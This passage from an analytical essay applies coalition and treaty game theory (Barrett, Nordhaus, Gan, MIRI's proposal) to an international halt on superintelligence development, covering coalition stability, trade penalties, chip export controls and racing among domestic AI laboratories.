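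Barrett's result holds even if every signatory keeps its promises. Perfect inspections would therefore leave the coalition at three states, because they deter members from cheating but give no state a reason to sign.

The model also suggests which states stay out. Each state wants a coalition to exist but would rather not be in it, so joining is a game of chicken. If states decide one after another, the early ones refuse and the last three have to join. A state that can convincingly rule out membership at the start leaves the burden to others.

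Coalitions can be much larger when states give up more by holding back. If each gives up 149.5, holding back is worthwhile only with at least 150 members, so a coalition of 150 needs every one of them. But if all 200 states then cooperated, each would have a net gain of only 50.5, compared with 197.5 if each gave up 2.5. Barrett concludes that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among nearly all states only when they have little to gain from cooperating.

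Other assumptions about costs give similar results. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties improve little on having no treaty when many countries share a resource. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, models countries that choose how much to cut their emissions. Stable coalitions in this model have two or three members, because each new member makes the treaty's demands stricter and leaving more tempting. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the carbon price would be twice as high as without any treaty but only a fifth of the efficient level.

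### When one outsider is enough

Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm, so a climate treaty among a third of emitters has some value. An AI halt may have very little value until every capable developer has joined or is unable to continue. Nobody appears to have published a model of coalition formation for this case. This is a serious gap because climate treaty models assume that partial cuts bring some benefit. Simple examples can at least show how the problem changes.

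Suppose there are n states with capable developers. Each loses 2.5 by holding back, and each gets 10 if all hold back but nothing if even one doesn't. A member that leaves avoids the loss of 2.5 but gives up the 10, so the full coalition is internally stable however large n is. No state can free-ride, because every member is as indispensable as in Barrett's coalition of three.

Trust becomes the obstacle instead. A state that holds back while anyone else continues has paid 2.5 for nothing, so this is an assurance game with many players. Restraint is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others hold back is above 25 per cent. When the others decide independently, each of them has to be more reliable as their number grows:

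| Capable states | Trust needed in each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 86% |

The example leaves out what a state could gain by racing alone. A state that values victory highly enough, or thinks the danger small enough, will leave the coalition even if everyone else is reliable. The more capable states there are, the more likely it is that at least one thinks this way. If each of five states independently has a 90 per cent chance of being worried enough to hold back, the chance that all five will hold back is only about 59 per cent.

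Reality may lie between this example and Barrett's. If five developers each independently have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the world has a 33 per cent chance of surviving. Stopping one developer raises this to 41 per cent, a gain of 8 points, while stopping the last one remaining adds 20 points. A partial halt therefore improves the chance of survival, but each developer that joins improves it by more than the one before.

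### Adding up the outsiders

A coalition that can't recruit every outsider has to consider their combined risk, because small risks add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that four outsiders each have a 5 per cent chance of building superintelligence before the coalition can respond. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 18.5 per cent.

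The risks are unlikely to be independent. A published algorithm or a stolen model could help all four outsiders at once. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of such a leak, and each outsider has a 32 per cent chance of success if it happens and a 2 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each outsider's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 15 per cent. However, the chance that two or more succeed rises from 1.4 to 4 per cent, and the coalition would find several simultaneous breakouts harder to stop. The outsiders' chances could also be negatively related, for instance if they compete for the same smuggled chips. The chance that at least one succeeds could then approach 20 per cent.

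The number of outsiders matters less than which states they are. If one outsider has a 15 per cent chance and three others have 1 per cent each, the total is about 17.5 per cent. Recruiting the strongest outsider reduces the total to 3 per cent, while recruiting all three weak ones reduces it only to 15 per cent. A coalition of two or three members, which climate economists find disappointingly small, could therefore remove most of the risk if it included the United States and China.

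States that can't build frontier AI matter mainly because they can supply the chip industry or host AI work. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as important members because they control parts of the chip supply chain. A host might rent out data centres, as countries in Southeast Asia already do for Chinese companies, or take in researchers whose work is illegal at home. MIRI worries that members could secretly move their own research to host countries, which would also undermine trust within the coalition.

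Most other states give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, but they can still free-ride on enforcement. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring outsiders, which is large relative to their economies. That cost is highest at the start, when few members must monitor many outsiders, so MIRI wants the United States, China and other large economies to pay most of it. Barrett's model fits this free-riding on enforcement better than it fits the halt itself.

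### Penalties for staying out

Threats to restart AI development are what Nordhaus calls internal penalties, because they use only the moves of the original game. An external penalty, such as a tariff, adds something from outside the game and so changes the payoffs. Nordhaus reports, drawing on Barrett's review of existing treaties, that few treaties for global public goods achieve much more than countries would have done anyway, and that the successful ones include external penalties.

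Barrett's main example is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restricted trade with non-members, which deterred free-riding and kept production from moving abroad. Cooperation was also easier to achieve than it would be for an AI halt. Barrett argues that the benefits so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals on its own. The treaty was needed mainly to bring in poorer countries.

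In Barrett's simple case, a state is better off by 1.5 if it stays out of a coalition that will carry on without it. Any penalty above 1.5 therefore makes it join, but a small coalition may be unable to impose that much. Suppose there are 40 states and each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.1. A coalition of three can impose a penalty of only 0.3. Once it has 16 members, the penalty is 1.6 and everyone else joins. Below that tipping point, the coalition falls back to three.

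Nordhaus's climate club is a coalition whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that don't. In Nordhaus's simulations, a fairly low tariff brings in most regions as long as the carbon price is no more than $50 a tonne. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, a later paper that uses a trade model, estimates that such a club would achieve 33 per cent of the ideal cut in emissions if the European Union started it alone, and 68 per cent if the United States and China were also members from the beginning. Carbon taxes at the border, without any penalty for staying out, would achieve 3.4 per cent.

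Barrett shows in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change* that a club is harder to start if outsiders retaliate against its members. Nordhaus assumes they won't, which Barrett finds implausible. In the example with 40 states, suppose each outsider also reduces each member's payoff by 0.1. A state that joins then enters a trade conflict with every state still outside, and the tipping point rises from 16 members to 28.

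Barrett also tested a club with groups of five people. They first played a game without trade penalties, in which the only equilibrium gave each player 17 points. They could then choose a version with penalties and retaliation. This version has two equilibria, one where nobody joins and each player gets 17 points, and one where everybody joins and each gets 22. A player gains by joining only if at least three of the other four join. In preliminary results, groups that played this version cooperated and earned significantly more. However, they had chosen to play it, so they may already have been more cooperative.

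Tariffs large enough to make countries cut carbon emissions may be far too small to make them hold back on AI. A country that expects superintelligence to bring permanent supremacy will accept a great loss of trade to get it. In the earlier example of two countries that disagreed about the danger, the less worried one would hold back only if it faced a penalty equal to half the value of winning. Trade penalties are better suited to suppliers, hosts and governments with little hope of winning.

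### Rewards for joining

A coalition can't withhold its main benefit, avoiding a catastrophe, from outsiders, but it can restrict other benefits to members. MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for useful applications, along with technical help for poorer countries. In Barrett's case, a reward above 1.5 has the same effect on a state's choice as a penalty of that size.

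If the threat of penalties persuades everyone to join, the coalition never has to carry it out, whereas it has to keep paying for rewards. But rewards don't provoke retaliation, and they can work while the coalition is still small. The computing clusters that make membership attractive are also a risk, because they have to stay under supervision in every country that hosts them.

### MIRI's case for a halt without everyone

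Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries". MIRI also says that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker". Both can be true if the halt can restrain states that haven't signed. MIRI would do this mainly through export controls, which make racing less likely to succeed by limiting access to chips, whereas a tariff makes racing less attractive.

The case rests on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits, and three companies, two Korean and one American, make most of the memory the chips need. MIRI thinks that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce the best AI hardware. The chips an outsider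 already had would wear out and become obsolete.

Other rules would close loopholes in the controls. Members would monitor their own clusters, partly to stop outsiders from renting them. They would ban their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting forbidden research anywhere. A member that wanted to leave would have to help dismantle its capacity to build superintelligence over 12 months. This last rule supports internal stability, because a state couldn't leave and keep the chips it had acquired as a member. If sanctions failed, the coalition would turn to sabotage and, in extreme cases, to destroying equipment.

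MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) doesn't rely on changing outsiders' payoffs, because it expects the prize to attract some powerful actors so strongly that nobody can deter them. The coalition therefore has to make it impossible for them to succeed. The paper compares the coalition to wartime alliances between rivals, such as that of the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. The comparison makes cooperation between the United States and China easier to imagine, but those allies faced an enemy that was already attacking. MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence is less clear, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A successful halt might make the danger look smaller every year.

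### Ways around the controls

MIRI itself lists many of the difficulties. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of them moving to an outsider could make a large difference. Monitoring has to cover states that may never try to develop advanced AI. If members of a previously stable coalition learn that a single outsider is close to superintelligence and doubt that they can stop it, those with their own chips may leave the halt and race, which could break up the coalition.

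Export controls also cause resentment, and they give a government that loses access to foreign chips a strong reason to build its own industry, even if it had no plan to develop superintelligence. China is trying to replicate every step of the supply chain, although MIRI describes its progress as slow. These efforts would add to a coalition's control over supply if China joined, but if it stayed out, it would be both the strongest competitor and a possible supplier to everyone else. MIRI's argument is therefore much stronger for a coalition that includes China than for one directed against it.

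Companies in states that join would have to compete with foreign firms that spend less on safety, so they might lobby their governments to stay out. MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members to protect these companies. A ban would reduce the pressure on governments at home, but it would give outsiders another reason to retaliate.

Chip controls could eventually fail if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power an outsider needs. Suppose an outsider has a thirtieth of the computing power it needs, and wear and obsolescence halve the value of its stock every three years. If better algorithms cut the need by two-thirds each year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite for recent progress, the outsider has enough after about four years. If the need only halves every two years, because most of the world has stopped the relevant research, it takes about 29 years. MIRI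 expects the slower case, since a state with few chips would have to make most of the progress alone. Chip controls therefore depend heavily on the research ban, which is harder to verify.

MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent for how the world treats a state that defies such an agreement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and suffered severe sanctions. This precedent is discouraging because a halt might not survive even one outsider building superintelligence, whereas the treaty has survived North Korea getting nuclear weapons.

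### Races among a member's own laboratories

Governments join treaties, but competing companies do most of the development, so a government that signs must first stop the race among its own companies. Barrett points out that firms, unlike states, can make court-enforceable contracts with each other when the law allows them to cooperate. A government can also bind firms directly, so a coalition of domestic firms doesn't have to be stable by itself.

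Gan's model of competing laboratories shows why voluntary restraint would probably fail. A laboratory that delays by a month loses r, the monthly discount on its future profits, and some of its chance of winning the commercial prize. In return, the industry's cumulative hazard falls, but only 1/N of that reduction comes out of the laboratory's own calculation, where N is the number of laboratories. In equilibrium, it accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the industry's hazard by at least

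Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves the odds of winning. Gan sets κ so that a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A common rule delays everyone equally and doesn't affect who wins, so its threshold is just r.

| Laboratories | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
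|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for 3 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(A point is 0.01 of cumulative hazard.) Gan chose κ to reproduce the row for three laboratories, so that row is an input. The differences between the rows are the model's result. Gan holds the industry's hazard at any common speed fixed, so the danger rises with the number of laboratories only because each one races harder. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, each one may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

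If only one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds all three.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms also mean more danger, because dividing an industry shifts its limited resources from safety to speed. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* adds that if a firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds, however, that when the race is nearly even, a small slowdown by one laboratory makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory gets without winning when there are three laboratories, or more than eight times when there are four. If the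 prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of them on safety. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make it less safe. Export controls that cut off chips to an outsider with one or two laboratories could therefore make its programme slower but more dangerous. That is worthwhile if the programme never finishes, but possibly harmful if the controls only delay it.

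A merger, a binding speed limit or a cautious public project could each reduce racing at home. Agreements between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and Gan notes that this applies even to the safety meetings planned under the White House Accord. Gan thinks the law could distinguish rules on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

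Gan finds one other way to end the domestic race. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. The laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. But outsiders could also read the findings and would need less time to catch up.
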